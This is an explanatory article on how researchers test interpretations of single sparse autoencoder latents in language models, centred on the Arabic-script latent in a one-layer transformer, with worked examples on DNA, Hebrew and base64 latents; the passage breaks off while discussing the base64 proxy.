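# Case Studies of Single Sparse Autoencoder Latents

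## What is a sparse autoencoder latent, and what does it mean to investigate one?

A sparse autoencoder is a small neural network that researchers train on the internal activity of a larger one, usually a language model. It rewrites each snapshot of that activity as a sum of a few components from a fixed list, which may contain millions. Each component is a *latent*, and the whole list is the autoencoder's *dictionary*. Researchers use these dictionaries to look for units inside a language model that a person can understand, and they have reported latents that respond to Arabic script, DNA sequences, the Golden Gate Bridge and errors in code. Nobody can study millions of latents one by one, and only a handful have had a *deep dive*, a close study that tests a stated interpretation of one latent with several separate checks.

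Many papers call a latent a "feature", but "latent" is clearer because "feature" can also mean a concept that the language model itself uses. *Beyond a Bag of Features* (2026) distinguishes the two words for this reason, and the glossary of *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* (2025) defines a latent as belonging to the autoencoder, not the data. An autoencoder can learn a latent that matches no concept in the model, and much of any investigation goes into checking whether this has happened.

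### Neurons that respond to unrelated things

A language model reads text as *tokens*, which are words, pieces of words or sometimes single bytes of a character. After each token it computes a score, or *logit*, for every token that might come next. The models discussed here are transformers. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes how they work as a running sum. The model turns each token into a vector (a list of numbers), and every layer reads that vector and adds its own result to it. This running sum is called the *residual stream*. Attention layers copy information from one token's stream to another's. An MLP ("multi-layer perceptron") layer works on one token at a time. It consists of neurons, each of which computes a weighted sum of the residual stream. In the simplest models, the neuron outputs that sum if it is positive and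 zero otherwise, a rule called ReLU. The numbers computed at any of these points while the model reads a token are the model's *activations*.

Neurons are poor units of study, though they seem like the natural choice. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) describes a neuron in a small language model that responds to a mixture of academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text, so someone who sees it fire learns very little. Neurons that respond to unrelated things like this are called *polysemantic*.

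The leading explanation is *superposition*, in which the network represents more concepts than it has dimensions by giving each concept its own direction in the space of activations instead of its own neuron. An n-dimensional space has at most n mutually perpendicular directions, but the number of almost perpendicular ones grows exponentially with n. Because these directions can overlap slightly, a readout along one also picks up a little of every other active direction that overlaps with it. This interference stays low if concepts are sparse, meaning that each is absent from most tokens, because overlapping directions are then seldom active together. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) demonstrates this in a tiny network that had to represent five inputs in two dimensions. When the inputs were nearly always present, the network kept the two most important and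 dropped the other three. At 80% sparsity it stored four, as two pairs of opposite directions. At 90% it stored all five, in the shape of a pentagon.

A polysemantic neuron doesn't prove superposition, though. Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, point out that perpendicular directions also produce polysemantic neurons if they don't line up with individual neurons. Bricken and colleagues give an example with one on-off neuron and four mutually exclusive contexts, each followed by a different token. The average prediction loss is ¾ ln 3 (about 0.8) if the neuron fires for only one context and ln 2 (about 0.7) if it fires for two, so training favours the polysemantic neuron even without superposition.

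### The equations and a worked example

An autoencoder has an encoder, which computes how active each latent is, and a decoder, which rebuilds the original activations from the active latents:

```
f_i(x) = ReLU(W_e (x − b_d) + b_e)_i
x ≈ b_d + Σ_i f_i(x) d_i
```

Here x is the activation vector for one token, and b_d is a fixed baseline that the encoder subtracts at the start and the decoder adds back at the end. W_e is a table of weights with one row per latent, and b_e holds one offset per latent, which can serve as a threshold. The result f_i(x) is the activation of latent i on this token, and the vector d_i is the latent's direction, which has length one. A latent consists of an activation that changes from token to token and a fixed direction that it adds to the reconstruction. Its encoder row and decoder direction can point in different directions. In an independent replication of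 the 2023 study, Neel Nanda found a median cosine similarity of only 0.5 between them (1 would mean the same direction).

Training adjusts the weights to minimise the average, over billions of tokens, of

```
‖x − x̂‖² + λ Σ_i f_i(x)
```

where x̂ is the reconstruction. The left-hand term is the squared error. The right-hand term is the L1 penalty, which charges a price λ for every unit of activation, so that a latent comes on only where it earns its keep in lower error. The fixed length of d_i closes a loophole, since the autoencoder could otherwise halve every activation, double every direction and dodge half the penalty.

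Suppose, for example, that a layer's activations are two numbers and the dictionary has three latents: one for French text with direction (1, 0), one for cooking with direction (0, 1), and one for questions with direction (−0.6, −0.8). The baseline is (1, 1), each encoder row equals its latent's direction, every offset is −0.2, and λ is 0.4.

A French token has x = (3, 1). Subtracting the baseline leaves (2, 0). The three weighted sums are 2, 0 and −1.2, the offsets bring them to 1.8, −0.2 and −1.4, and ReLU sets the negative ones to zero. Only the French latent is active, at 1.8. The reconstruction is (1, 1) + 1.8 × (1, 0) = (2.8, 1), with a squared error of 0.04 and a penalty of 0.4 × 1.8 = 0.72, for a total loss of 0.76. An activation of 2 would have reconstructed x exactly, but the penalty would have raised the total to 0.8. The L1 penalty therefore makes activations systematically too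 low, a known defect called shrinkage.

| Token | x | French | Cooking | Questions | Reconstruction | Squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| French | (3, 1) | 1.8 | 0 | 0 | (2.8, 1) | 0.04 |
| Question | (−0.2, −0.6) | 0 | 0 | 1.8 | (−0.08, −0.44) | 0.04 |
| French question | (1.8, −0.6) | 0.6 | 0 | 0.6 | (1.24, 0.52) | 1.57 |

The first of the two numbers in x changes for both French and questions, and the second changes for both cooking and questions, so neither number corresponds to a single concept, although each latent does. This breaks down in the last row, where two concepts are present at full strength. Their directions partly cancel, and each latent comes out at a third of its proper value. Real layers have hundreds or thousands of dimensions, so overlaps can be much smaller than in this example, but the method still depends on few latents being active at once.

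### The two models behind the classic cases

The early detailed studies of single latents come from Anthropic. Bricken and colleagues worked on a transformer with one attention layer and one MLP layer, a residual stream of 128 numbers and 512 MLP neurons. They trained it on 100 billion tokens of the Pile, a public text collection, and then trained autoencoders on 8 billion of its MLP activation vectors. The dictionaries ranged from 512 to 131,072 latents. Most of the published analysis concerns a dictionary called A/1, which has 4,096 latents, or eight per neuron. A model this small is a poor guide to what a large one has learned, but its MLP layer feeds almost directly into the output, so one can calculate how a latent affects the next-token scores.

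The label A/1/3450 means latent 3450, the Arabic-script latent, in dictionary run 1 on transformer A. A name such as A/neurons/489 refers to an ordinary neuron. The team also trained transformer B, identical except for its random starting point, to look for the same latents in both models.

In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) applied the method to Claude 3 Sonnet, a commercial model of undisclosed size that Anthropic released in March 2024. They trained three dictionaries on the residual stream at the middle layer, with 1,048,576, 4,194,304 and 33,554,432 latents, called 1M, 4M and 34M. The Golden Gate Bridge latent is 34M/31164353. In all three dictionaries, fewer than 300 latents were active on an average token, and the reconstructions accounted for at least 65% of the variance in the activations, leaving up to 35% that the latents did not capture.

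Dictionary size affects what a single latent stands for. In *latent splitting*, several narrower latents in a larger dictionary replace one broad latent from a smaller one. A/4, a larger dictionary on the same one-layer model, has over a hundred latents that respond mainly to the word "the", each in a different kind of text. In *absorption*, a general latent fails to fire on a case it should cover because a more specific latent fires instead. For example, a latent for bridges might stay at zero on the Golden Gate Bridge because that bridge has its own latent. A *dead latent* never activates on a large sample of tokens, and the others are *alive*.

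### What a researcher sees on opening a latent

Bricken and colleagues published a browsable page for every latent in A/1. Each page prominently lists the latent's *top examples*, the text snippets on which it is most active, with each token shaded by activation. Below them are snippets from evenly spaced activation bands between the maximum and zero, so that a reader can check whether the same interpretation fits both weak and strong activations.

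The page also lists *logit weights*, which show how much an active latent directly raises or lowers the model's score for each possible next token. Researchers compute them by multiplying the latent's direction by the weights that lead from the MLP layer to the output, with an approximation for a rescaling step. The French latent in the toy example should raise the scores of French words. In a deep model, later layers also process the direction, so logit weights capture only part of the latent's effect.

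*Ablation* measures a latent's effect on the model's predictions for actual text. The researcher sets the latent's activation to zero, runs the rest of the model, and records how much the probability of each token in the passage changes. In the toy example, ablating the French latent on x = (3, 1) subtracts 1.8 × (1, 0), so the rest of the model receives (1.2, 1). If the next word is French and its probability drops, the latent was raising that probability. Ablation can reveal cases that logit weights miss, such as a latent that raises the logits of certain tokens but is active only where something else has already made those tokens very unlikely.

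Logit weights and ablation are especially useful evidence because the autoencoder's loss depends only on x, not on the model's output. A latent could in principle pick up a pattern in the training text that the model doesn't use, and then there would be no reason to expect its downstream effects to match its top examples.

### Why top examples mislead

A label based only on a latent's ten strongest snippets can mislead, because what the snippets share may depend on the dataset they come from. *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT* (Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues, 2021) showed this for neurons in BERT, an older language model from Google. For neuron 221, the top sentences from each of three datasets had a clear pattern, but the pattern was different each time. The top sentences from a collection of Quora questions were all questions about the meaning of a song. Those from Wikipedia opened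 with a date and reported an event, and those from novels described characters pulling an object out of a pocket or briefcase.

The controls are more worrying than the anecdote, because an arbitrary direction in BERT's activation space looked as meaningful as a neuron. Annotators looked at sets of ten sentences without knowing whether these were top examples or a random draw. Both annotators found a pattern for 20 of 25 neurons (80%), 27 of 33 random directions (82%), and 4 of 29 random sets of sentences (14%). Random directions apparently looked meaningful because nearby points in that space tend to represent similar sentences, so the far end of any direction holds a cluster of related text. The percentages don't carry over to latents, since the experiment used neurons and whole-sentence vectors, but the warning about judging a direction by its top examples still applies.

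Top examples also leave out a latent's weaker activations. Bricken and colleagues remark that many polysemantic neurons seem to have a single meaning until one looks at their weaker activations, which is why the page shows the whole range. Even a label that fits the whole range describes only a correlation between the latent's activation and the input. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) makes this criticism of highly activating examples in general, and Templeton and colleagues concede that a latent could respond to something consistently and have no function in the model.

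### Testing an interpretation

A latent's *specificity* is how often the hypothesised concept is present when the latent is active, and its *sensitivity* is how often the latent is active when the concept is present. If a latent fires on 100 tokens in a sample, 90 of them in Arabic script, and the sample contains 300 Arabic tokens, its specificity is 90% and its sensitivity is 30%. (Statisticians would call these precision and recall, and they use "specificity" for something else.) This latent is a reliable sign of Arabic when it fires, but its inactivity is only weak evidence that Arabic is absent, so it would miss most Arabic tokens if used as an alarm.

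Counting requires an independent way to tell whether the concept is present. For simple contexts, researchers build a *proxy*, a computable score for whether a piece of text belongs to the hypothesised context. Bricken and colleagues used the logarithm of P(s | context) / P(s), which is high when a string s is much more likely in, say, a DNA sequence than in text generally. Nobody has such a formula for sarcasm or bugs in code, so researchers usually rely on a language model's judgement instead. The fullest version of this is *automated interpretation*, in which a language model writes a label for the latent from examples, and a score measures how well the label predicts the latent's activations on text not used to write it.

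*Clamping*, also called *pinning* or *steering*, means fixing a latent's activation at a chosen value while the model runs, often far above any value seen in ordinary text, and reading the model's output. At every token, Templeton and colleagues split the activations into the autoencoder's reconstruction and the leftover error, change one latent in the reconstruction, and add the error back unchanged. In the toy example, clamping the questions latent to 5 on the French token x = (3, 1) adds 5 × (−0.6, −0.8) and gives the later layers (0, −3). If the model then starts asking questions, that is evidence for the label. Ablation tests what a latent contributes on text where it is already active, whereas clamping mostly activates it where it would have been inactive.

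## How was the Arabic-script latent investigated?

Latent A/1/3450 is active on text in Arabic script, which Farsi and Urdu also use. Bricken and colleagues studied it in the most detail and applied the same protocol, with small changes, to a few other latents. They picked latents whose contexts a computer can easily recognise, so this case can't show how an ordinary latent would fare. For each latent, they tried to establish five claims.

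| Claim | Test | What a pass makes unlikely |
|---|---|---|
| Specificity: when the latent is active, the context is usually present | Share of active tokens that a proxy marks as Arabic | The latent responds to several unrelated things |
| Sensitivity: when the context is present, the latent is usually active | Correlation with the proxy, and a look at the missed tokens | The latent covers only a corner of Arabic text |
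| Fitting downstream effects | Logit weights, ablation, clamping | The latent tracks a pattern that the model doesn't use |
| No matching neuron | Search for the neuron with the most similar activations | The autoencoder merely copied a neuron |
| A counterpart in a second model | Search for a similar latent in transformer B | The latent is an accident of one training run |

The team put more weight on specificity than on sensitivity. Polysemantic neurons typically fire on clearly unrelated things, so a unit active only in one rare context can't be polysemantic in the usual way, even if it doesn't fire on every instance of that context.

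### A score for Arabic script

The proxy for Arabic script scores every token with the log-likelihood ratio mentioned earlier:

```
score(s) = ln [ P(s | context) / P(s) ]
```

Here s is a string that ends at the token in question, and P(s) is its probability in the training data as a whole. A score of zero means that the string is as likely in the context as in the data as a whole, and a score of 3 means that it is about 20 times as likely in the context. Bricken and colleagues used logarithms because an active latent adds to the model's logits, which are logarithmic, so they expected activations to track a log-likelihood.

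They estimated P(s) with a *unigram* model, which treats tokens as independent and multiplies their frequencies. If one token makes up 1 in 1,000 of the data and another 1 in 10,000, P(s) for the pair is 1 in 10 million. For contexts defined by a set of characters, they multiplied a probability for each character. For DNA, A, T, C and G each get 1/4. If the two tokens spell six DNA letters, P(s | DNA) is (1/4)⁶, or 1 in 4,096, and the score is ln(10,000,000/4,096), about 7.8. For base64, each of the 64 characters gets 1/64 and any other character gets 10⁻¹⁰.

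Arabic words are not random strings of letters, so for scripts the team used Bayes' rule:

```
P(s | Arabic) = P(Arabic | s) · P(s) / P(Arabic)
```

Substituting this into the score cancels P(s), and the unigram estimate drops out:

```
score(s) = ln [ P(Arabic | s) / P(Arabic) ]
```

A computer can calculate P(Arabic | s) from the characters in s because Unicode, the standard that gives every character a number, keeps Arabic script in its own blocks. The probability is 1 if every character in the string is from those blocks and 10⁻¹⁰ otherwise. Arabic makes up 0.13% of the training tokens, so a purely Arabic string scores ln(1/0.0013), about 6.6, while a string with even one non-Arabic character scores about −16.4.

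The tokenizer complicates this by splitting many Arabic characters into two tokens. For example, it splits the letter ث into `\xd8` and `\xab`, the two bytes that encode it. A single byte doesn't belong to a Unicode block, so the team sampled random occurrences of each such token and used the fraction that came from Arabic text. A byte that came from Arabic text half the time would score ln(0.5/0.0013), about 6.0.

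A latent's activation can also depend on the tokens before the current one, so the team scored several strings of different lengths, all ending at the current token, and kept the highest score. Suppose an English sentence quotes the letter ث. At its second byte, `\xab`, the byte alone may score low, the pair `\xd8\xab` scores 6.6 as a complete Arabic character, and any longer string includes English letters and scores −16.4, so the maximum is 6.6. At a full stop after an Arabic sentence, every string contains the full stop, which lies outside the Arabic blocks, so the highest score is −16.4. The proxy therefore counts shared punctuation and line breaks as non-Arabic even in the middle of an Arabic page. Because it tests only for Arabic script, it also can't distinguish Arabic from Farsi or Urdu.

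### Specificity and the case for strong activations

By this measure, 81% of the tokens on which A/1/3450 is active are in Arabic script, about 620 times the share in the data overall. The share rises with the strength of the activation, from only 25% where the latent is barely active to 98% where its activation is above 5. Even 25% is about 190 times the base rate, so the weak activations are far from random.

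Bricken and colleagues offer three explanations for the latent's weak activations and don't choose between them. The proxy may be wrong, since it rejects punctuation and line breaks, and in one of their examples the latent fires on a line break that the proxy scores low. The model may be unsure. If activation measures something like confidence, weak activations should be wrong fairly often, and a one-layer model that reads some letters a byte at a time has little evidence to work with. Or the dictionary may be too small, in which case concepts without their own latent weakly activate many others. If the proxy is wrong, the true specificity is above 81%, but if the dictionary is too small, A/1/3450 is slightly polysemantic.

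The team argues that weak activations matter least, whatever causes them. In a one-layer model, a latent's contribution passes almost linearly into the next-token scores, so an activation of 6 changes them about 12 times as much as an activation of 0.5. The team therefore replotted the latent's activations with each one weighted by its size, which they call an expected value plot. In this plot, most of the total activation comes from Arabic text.

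A simplified example shows how much weighting tokens by activation can change the Arabic share. Suppose the latent activates at either 0.5, where 25% of tokens are Arabic, or 6, where 98% are. For 81% of all active tokens to be Arabic, as reported, about 77% must have an activation of 6. Arabic tokens then account for 96% of the summed activation.

The argument is solid for a model with one layer. For deeper models, Bricken and colleagues say it rests on conjecture and heuristics and is guaranteed to hold only for sufficiently small activations. It also concerns the latent's effect on the model's predictions. Someone using the latent to detect Arabic text would still have to choose a threshold, because without one a weak false positive would count as a detection just as a strong activation would.

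### Sensitivity and the missing tokens

For sensitivity, the main figure is a Pearson correlation of 0.74 between the latent's activation and the proxy, cut off at zero, over 40 million tokens. A correlation mixes sensitivity with specificity, but one can roughly separate the two. If the latent were simply on or off, and if both the latent and Arabic text were rare, then

```
correlation ≈ √(specificity × sensitivity)
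```

Solving for sensitivity gives 0.74²/0.81, or about 68%. In a million tokens, 1,300 of them Arabic, the latent would be active on about 880 of the Arabic tokens and about 200 others.

This is only an approximation because real activations vary in strength, which can move the estimate either way. Since nearly all of the latent's strong activations fall on Arabic, the 0.81 in the denominator should be closer to 1, which lowers the estimate to about 55%. But a latent that is active on every Arabic token at uneven strength would still correlate imperfectly with a yes-or-no proxy, so missed tokens may not explain all of the correlation's shortfall from 1. If the standard deviation of the activations on Arabic tokens is half their mean, the estimate rises to about 68%, and if it is 70% of the mean, to about 82%. A sensitivity of two thirds is a sensible guess, but the published correlation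 doesn't determine it.

In the random examples, A/1/3450 does not fire on five instances of the prefix ال ("al-"), the Arabic equivalent of "the", where another Arabic-script latent, A/1/3134, fires. When the tokenizer splits a character into two tokens, A/1/3450 typically fires only on the last, while A/1/3399 fires on the first. Bricken and colleagues also list A/1/1466 as a contributor.

Part of the apparent shortfall therefore comes from counting by token. If the tokenizer splits every letter of a word in two and the latent fires only on the second half of each, it responds to every letter but its sensitivity by token is 50%. A plausible reason for having separate latents for the two halves is that the model should predict a byte that completes the character after the first half, but can predict a new character after the second. The team describes the same pattern in Tamil, and considers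 it natural for the model to alternate between one latent for the first token of a character and another for the second.

"Arabic script" is a slightly too broad label for A/1/3450, which activates on most Arabic tokens but misses some in a consistent pattern. To tell whether a given token is Arabic, one needs to read several latents together. These latents' directions lie close to one another in the team's map of the whole dictionary, which helps to find such groups.

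### Effects on the model's predictions

Everything so far concerns which text activates the latent, but the model may not use what the latent detects. The one-layer model's 512 MLP neurons feed a residual stream of only 128 numbers, so at least 384 of the 512 dimensions of the activation space have no effect on its predictions. The autoencoder's loss treats errors in those dimensions like any others, so training could produce a latent that detects Arabic perfectly but points in a direction that doesn't affect the predictions.

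The downstream checks can rule this out because the autoencoder's training does not use the model's output. If the latent's direction still raises the scores of Arabic tokens, the latent must have captured something that the model uses. The activation tests do not establish that, even though the proxy is defined independently of the autoencoder.

The first of these checks is a calculation from the weights alone:

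```
logit weights of latent i = d_i · W_down · π · L · W_unembed
```

W_down holds the MLP layer's output weights, and W_unembed converts the result into a score for every token. The two matrices that sit between W_down and W_unembed approximate the rescaling step. π removes the mean, and L multiplies each number by a fixed factor. Adding the same amount to every score leaves the probabilities unchanged, so the team shifted the results to give the median token a weight of zero.

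For A/1/3450, most tokens cluster around zero, and a much smaller cluster lies far to the right. The small cluster contains Arabic characters and pieces of them, especially `\xd8` and `\xd9`, which are often the first halves of characters in the basic Arabic block. This fits the activation pattern, since the latent fires at the end of one Arabic character and raises the likelihood of tokens that begin the next.

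Logit weights can overstate a latent's influence if something else has already made the same tokens very unlikely, if the weights are too small to matter once multiplied by real activations, or if the fixed rescaling is a poor approximation. To guard against all three problems, the team ablated the latent by replacing the activation vector x with x − f_i(x) d_i at every token in a passage. This leaves the rest of the vector unchanged, including whatever the autoencoder failed to reconstruct.

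In one short passage where A/1/3450 was active on every token, ablating it made the model worse at predicting all the Arabic-script tokens and better at predicting a full stop. Ablation had the same but smaller effects in passages where the latent was about half as active. The only tokens that the latent made less likely were punctuation marks that other scripts also use.

For example, if the latent has an activation of 5 and a logit weight of 0.6 on the next Arabic token, ablating it lowers that token's score by 3. If the other scores don't change, the token's odds fall by a factor of e³, about 20, so a probability of 50% becomes about 5%.

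For the clamping test, the team gave the model the text "1,2,3,4,5,6,7,8,9,10", which has no connection with Arabic and has an obvious continuation even for a model this weak. They then fixed A/1/3450 at its highest observed activation, and the model continued with Arabic text.

These three results are not fully independent. In a one-layer model, the path from the MLP layer to the output is nearly linear, so large logit weights on Arabic tokens almost guarantee that clamping the latent high will produce Arabic. Clamping therefore mostly confirms the logit-weight calculation. Ablation adds more because it shows that the latent improves predictions on text where it is naturally active and the rest of the model also contributes.

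*Language Defaults Before Content* (2026), a study of multilingual text generation, notes that manipulating an autoencoder's latents, as ablation does, cannot reveal the effect of anything the autoencoder fails to reconstruct. For A/1, the missing part is sizeable. When Bricken and colleagues replaced the MLP activations with the autoencoder's reconstruction, the model lost 21% of the improvement in prediction that the MLP layer provides. Some information about Arabic may be in the missing part. The other Arabic latents also stay active while A/1/3450 is set to zero, so the test shows that this latent contributes to predicting Arabic but probably understates how much the whole group contributes.

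### The search for a matching neuron

Some neurons have one clear meaning, and the autoencoder might have just copied one of them. The team looked for neurons with any Arabic script in their top 20 examples and found only one. Of that neuron's 20 examples, one was Arabic, 18 were English and one was Cyrillic.

The latent's direction also doesn't point along any one neuron. It has length one, so an even spread over the 512 neurons would give each a coefficient of magnitude about 0.04. Instead, 27 neurons have coefficients of magnitude at least 0.1. The three largest in magnitude are all negative, so the latent lowers the reconstructed activations of those neurons when it is active.

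Such a mixture could still be nearly equivalent to a single neuron, if that neuron did most of the detecting and the others only cancelled its false positives. To check for this, the team compared activations over about 40 million tokens to find the neuron that correlates best with the latent. They preferred this to picking the neuron with the largest coefficient, which had occasionally missed a similar neuron in earlier experiments.

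The neuron that best matched the latent was A/neurons/489, which responds to a mixture of non-English languages. Arabic makes up a small fraction of the text that activates it, many of the tokens it raises most are Russian or Korean, and its weights on Arabic tokens are very slightly positive on the whole, with some negative. Bricken and colleagues think superposition plausibly explains this mixture. Two languages seldom appear in the same passage, so a neuron that responds to several causes little confusion, and the combination of active neurons can identify the language. If one neuron fires for Arabic and Russian and another for Arabic and Korean, both firing together would indicate Arabic.

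Someone who studied this model neuron by neuron would therefore almost certainly have missed the Arabic-script direction. The finding shows that the autoencoder did more than relabel a neuron. But a direction can differ from every neuron and still be arbitrary, and the BERT experiment found apparent patterns in random directions as often as in neurons. Evidence that the direction is a good one has to come from the proxy and the downstream effects.

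### The counterpart in a second model

The team also trained a dictionary on transformer B, which is identical to transformer A except for its random initialization, using activations from different tokens. They compared A/1/3450 with every latent in that dictionary over 40,960,000 tokens and found the highest activation correlation, 0.91, with B/1/1334. This latent also responds to Arabic script and is somewhat more specific than A/1/3450 at activations between 0 and 1. Ablating it has similar effects to ablating A/1/3450.

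The two latents seem to have similar effects on Arabic tokens, even though their logit weights correlate at only 0.23. In a scatter plot of the weights, the Arabic tokens sit together in the top right corner, where both latents raise them strongly, while nearly all the other tokens form a cloud around zero with little relation between the two models. Bricken and colleagues attribute the cloud to interference. They argue that the model would ideally set those weights to zero, but the latent's direction overlaps with others in superposition, so every unrelated token gets a small accidental weight. These accidental weights differ between the two models, and they dominate the correlation because unrelated tokens vastly outnumber Arabic ones.

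A calculation with invented numbers shows that this explanation can work. It assumes that 1% of the vocabulary is Arabic tokens whose weights average 5.5 in both models, that the other tokens' weights average zero, and that every weight has independent noise with a standard deviation of 1. Both latents then raise the same tokens, but their logit weights correlate at only 0.23.

A starker example is a pair of latents that fire on abbreviations for the PLOS scientific journals in citations. Their activations correlate at 0.98, but their logit weights correlate negatively. The only token with a high weight in both models is the full stop that comes next in such citations. To compare latents across the dictionary more fairly, the team multiplied each activation by the logit weight of the token that came next, which ignores weights on tokens that never occur in that position. By this measure,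 latents with similar activations in the two models mostly had similar effects.

The match with B/1/1334 makes it unlikely that A/1/3450 is a fluke of one training run, but the team acknowledges that this is weak replication. Both transformers processed the same text, so a pattern that came from the text rather than from anything the models learned would appear in both.

As a separate control for that worry, the team shuffled the entries of each of transformer A's weight matrices and trained an autoencoder on the shuffled model. Shuffling destroys what the model has learned but keeps the same set of numbers. Many of the autoencoder's latents fired on a single token, such as "file" or a full stop. Others fired on seemingly arbitrary parts of recognisable contexts such as code, and the team could make little sense of them. Some selectivity for kinds of text evidently comes from the data alone,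 but the trained model adds a good deal.

Arabic-script latents also seem to exist in much larger models. Neuronpedia, a website for browsing dictionaries, lists a latent labelled "arabic script and symbols" in a dictionary of about 262,000 latents for Google's Gemma 3 27B. A language model wrote that label, so it is a reason to run these checks on the latent, not a substitute for them.

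## What did the same checks show for DNA, base64, Hebrew and HTML latents?

Bricken and colleagues repeated the Arabic protocol on three more latents from A/1: one for DNA sequences, one for Hebrew, and one for base64, a way of writing arbitrary data as ordinary letters and digits. They also traced a group of four HTML latents in a smaller dictionary but did not run the five checks on them. The table gives the scores, with the Arabic latent for comparison.

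| Latent | Correlation with proxy | Most similar neuron (correlation) | Counterpart in transformer B (correlation) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arabic script, A/1/3450 | 0.74 | A/neurons/489 (not stated) | B/1/1334 (0.91) |
| DNA, A/1/2937 | 0.8 | A/neurons/67 (not stated) | B/1/3680 (0.92) |
| Hebrew, A/1/416 | 0.55 | A/neurons/489 (0.1) | B/1/1901 (0.92) |
| Base64, A/1/2357 | 0.38 | A/neurons/470 (0.18) | B/1/2165 (0.85) |

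None of the latents is a copy of a neuron. DNA makes up a tiny fraction of the text that activates A/neurons/67, and the neuron with the largest coefficient in the DNA latent's direction has no DNA among its top examples. The same mixed-language neuron is closest to both the Hebrew and Arabic latents, and no neuron in the model has text from the main Hebrew Unicode block in its top examples. Base64 comes nearest to having its own neuron, A/neurons/470, but that neuron also responds to code, HTML labels and parts of URLs, and it mostly promotes other tokens, such as filename endings.

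The proxy scores vary much more than the scores in the last column. The base64 latent correlates at only 0.38 with its proxy but at 0.85 with its counterpart in a separately trained model. If each base64 latent followed the proxy loosely and otherwise fired at random, their correlation with each other would be the product of their correlations with the proxy, or about 0.38 × 0.38 = 0.14 if both score the same. The same calculation gives 0.30 for Hebrew and 0.64 for DNA, but the observed correlation is 0.92 for both. The latents in the two models therefore share a firing pattern that the proxies don't capture. As with the Arabic latent, a match between two models trained on the same text is weak evidence that the pattern is meaningful, but it makes random misfiring a poor explanation for the low proxy scores.

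### DNA and a proxy that is too strict

A/1/2937 activates on long uppercase strings of A, T, C and G, the letters for the four bases of DNA. Take two three-letter tokens, such as TGG and AGT, and suppose that each makes up one in a million of the training tokens. The DNA proxy then scores the pair as follows:

```
P(s)       = 10⁻⁶ × 10⁻⁶ = 10⁻¹²
P(s | DNA) = (1/4)⁶ ≈ 2.4 × 10⁻⁴
score(s)   = ln(2.4 × 10⁸) ≈ 19
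```

This is too high to be a true likelihood ratio. If DNA makes up one token in 10,000, no string can be more than 10,000 times as likely in DNA as in the data overall, because the data overall includes the DNA. The highest possible score would therefore be ln 10,000, about 9. The unigram estimate overshoots because it treats the two tokens as independent, but in real text a DNA token usually follows another. This matters little here, because the scores fall into two separate groups and the team kept only their sign.

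A single token is much weaker evidence. CAT could be a stretch of DNA, but it could also be the animal's name in capital letters or a kind of medical scan. If CAT makes up one in 100,000 tokens, it is about 1,560 times as likely in DNA as in text overall, and it scores ln(100,000/64), or about 7.4. Despite this high score, only 16% of CAT tokens would come from DNA if DNA makes up one token in 10,000. The team therefore always scored groups of at least two tokens.

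The resulting yes-or-no proxy has a correlation of 0.8 with the latent. All ten random examples with an activation above 6 were DNA sequences, but at lower activations the latent often fired where the proxy did not. To find out which was wrong, the team read random examples at four activation levels, including zero, both where the proxy fired and where it didn't. In all but two of the disagreements, the latent correctly indicated DNA that the proxy had rejected. The proxy misses sequences with spaces (such as TGG AGT), punctuation or missing bases.

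The DNA latent fires on the token `'-`, which isn't DNA but is usually followed by it. Biologists call the two ends of a DNA strand 5' and 3', and often write sequences in the form 5'-TCT. Ablating the latent made the model worse at predicting the sequence after this prefix, so firing there is useful to the model. "DNA is coming next" therefore describes the latent a little better than "this is DNA".

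In another DNA sequence from the grid, the proxy fired and the latent did not, though the latent began firing on the next token. The latent may miss the first few tokens of a sequence, but by the end of a long one it is the only active latent. Arabic text, by contrast, activates several latents.

The proxy's errors could explain the whole shortfall from a perfect score. By the approximation used for the Arabic latent, a latent that was active on every DNA token and no others would score √0.64 = 0.8 if the proxy missed 36% of those tokens. The published examples aren't enough to determine the actual miss rate. Reading disagreements by eye is also a slightly generous test, because a reader who knows the label can interpret it broadly enough to fit them. Scoring a corrected proxy on fresh text would have been a stricter test. The ablation result and the logit weights don't have this weakness.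 The top tokens by logit weight are all combinations of bases, such as AGT and GCC, and the counterpart in transformer B raises the logits of the same kind of tokens.

### Hebrew and the latent for half a letter

The Hebrew latent, A/1/416, has a lower score, partly because it fires weakly on other things, especially other languages with their own scripts. At high activations, it is very specific to Hebrew. The proxy rejects some of the high-activation tokens, but these seem to be mostly spaces and punctuation, which the Arabic proxy also wrongly rejected.

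Bricken and colleagues suggest that a second latent, A/1/1016, may explain part of the Hebrew latent's low sensitivity, because it fires on some of the tokens the Hebrew latent misses. In UTF-8, the standard way of storing text as bytes, most letters in the basic Hebrew block begin with the byte `\xd7`. The letter א, for instance, is `\xd7` followed by `\x90`. A/1/1016 fires on `\xd7` and predicts the byte that completes the letter.

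In the extreme case where A/1/416 fired only on the second half of every letter, its correlation with the proxy would be at most √0.5, about 0.71. Uneven activation strength would lower this further, to about 0.58 if the standard deviation of the activations on Hebrew tokens were 70% of their mean. These two effects could therefore bring the correlation close to the observed 0.55 without any false positives. But the latent does activate weakly on other scripts, and the published figures don't show how much of the low correlation comes from those activations and how much from partial or uneven firing on Hebrew.

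The logit weights are consistent with the two latents alternating. A/1/416 raises the logits of Hebrew characters and of the incomplete pieces that begin them, including `\xd7`. That byte activates A/1/1016, which raises the logits of the bytes that complete a letter.

### Base64 and a proxy that is too broad

Base64 encodes every six bits of a file as one of 64 characters (A–Z, a–z, 0–9, + and /), so three bytes become four characters. Email attachments and cryptographic keys often use this encoding, and the result looks like random letters and digits.

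The proxy measures only whether a string looks more like random alphanumeric characters than like average text. Hexadecimal strings, which write numbers with the sixteen symbols 0–9 and A–F, pass this test easily. If the tokens 3F and A9 each make up one in 100,000 of the data, then P(s) is 10⁻¹⁰, P(s | base64) is (1/64)⁴ or about 6 × 10⁻⁸, and the score is about 6.4, so the proxy counts the pair as base64. A hexadecimal proxy with a probability of 1/16 per character would give it a score of about 11.9. Bricken and colleagues found that the same method works for hexadecimal but didn't use it in the published analysis.

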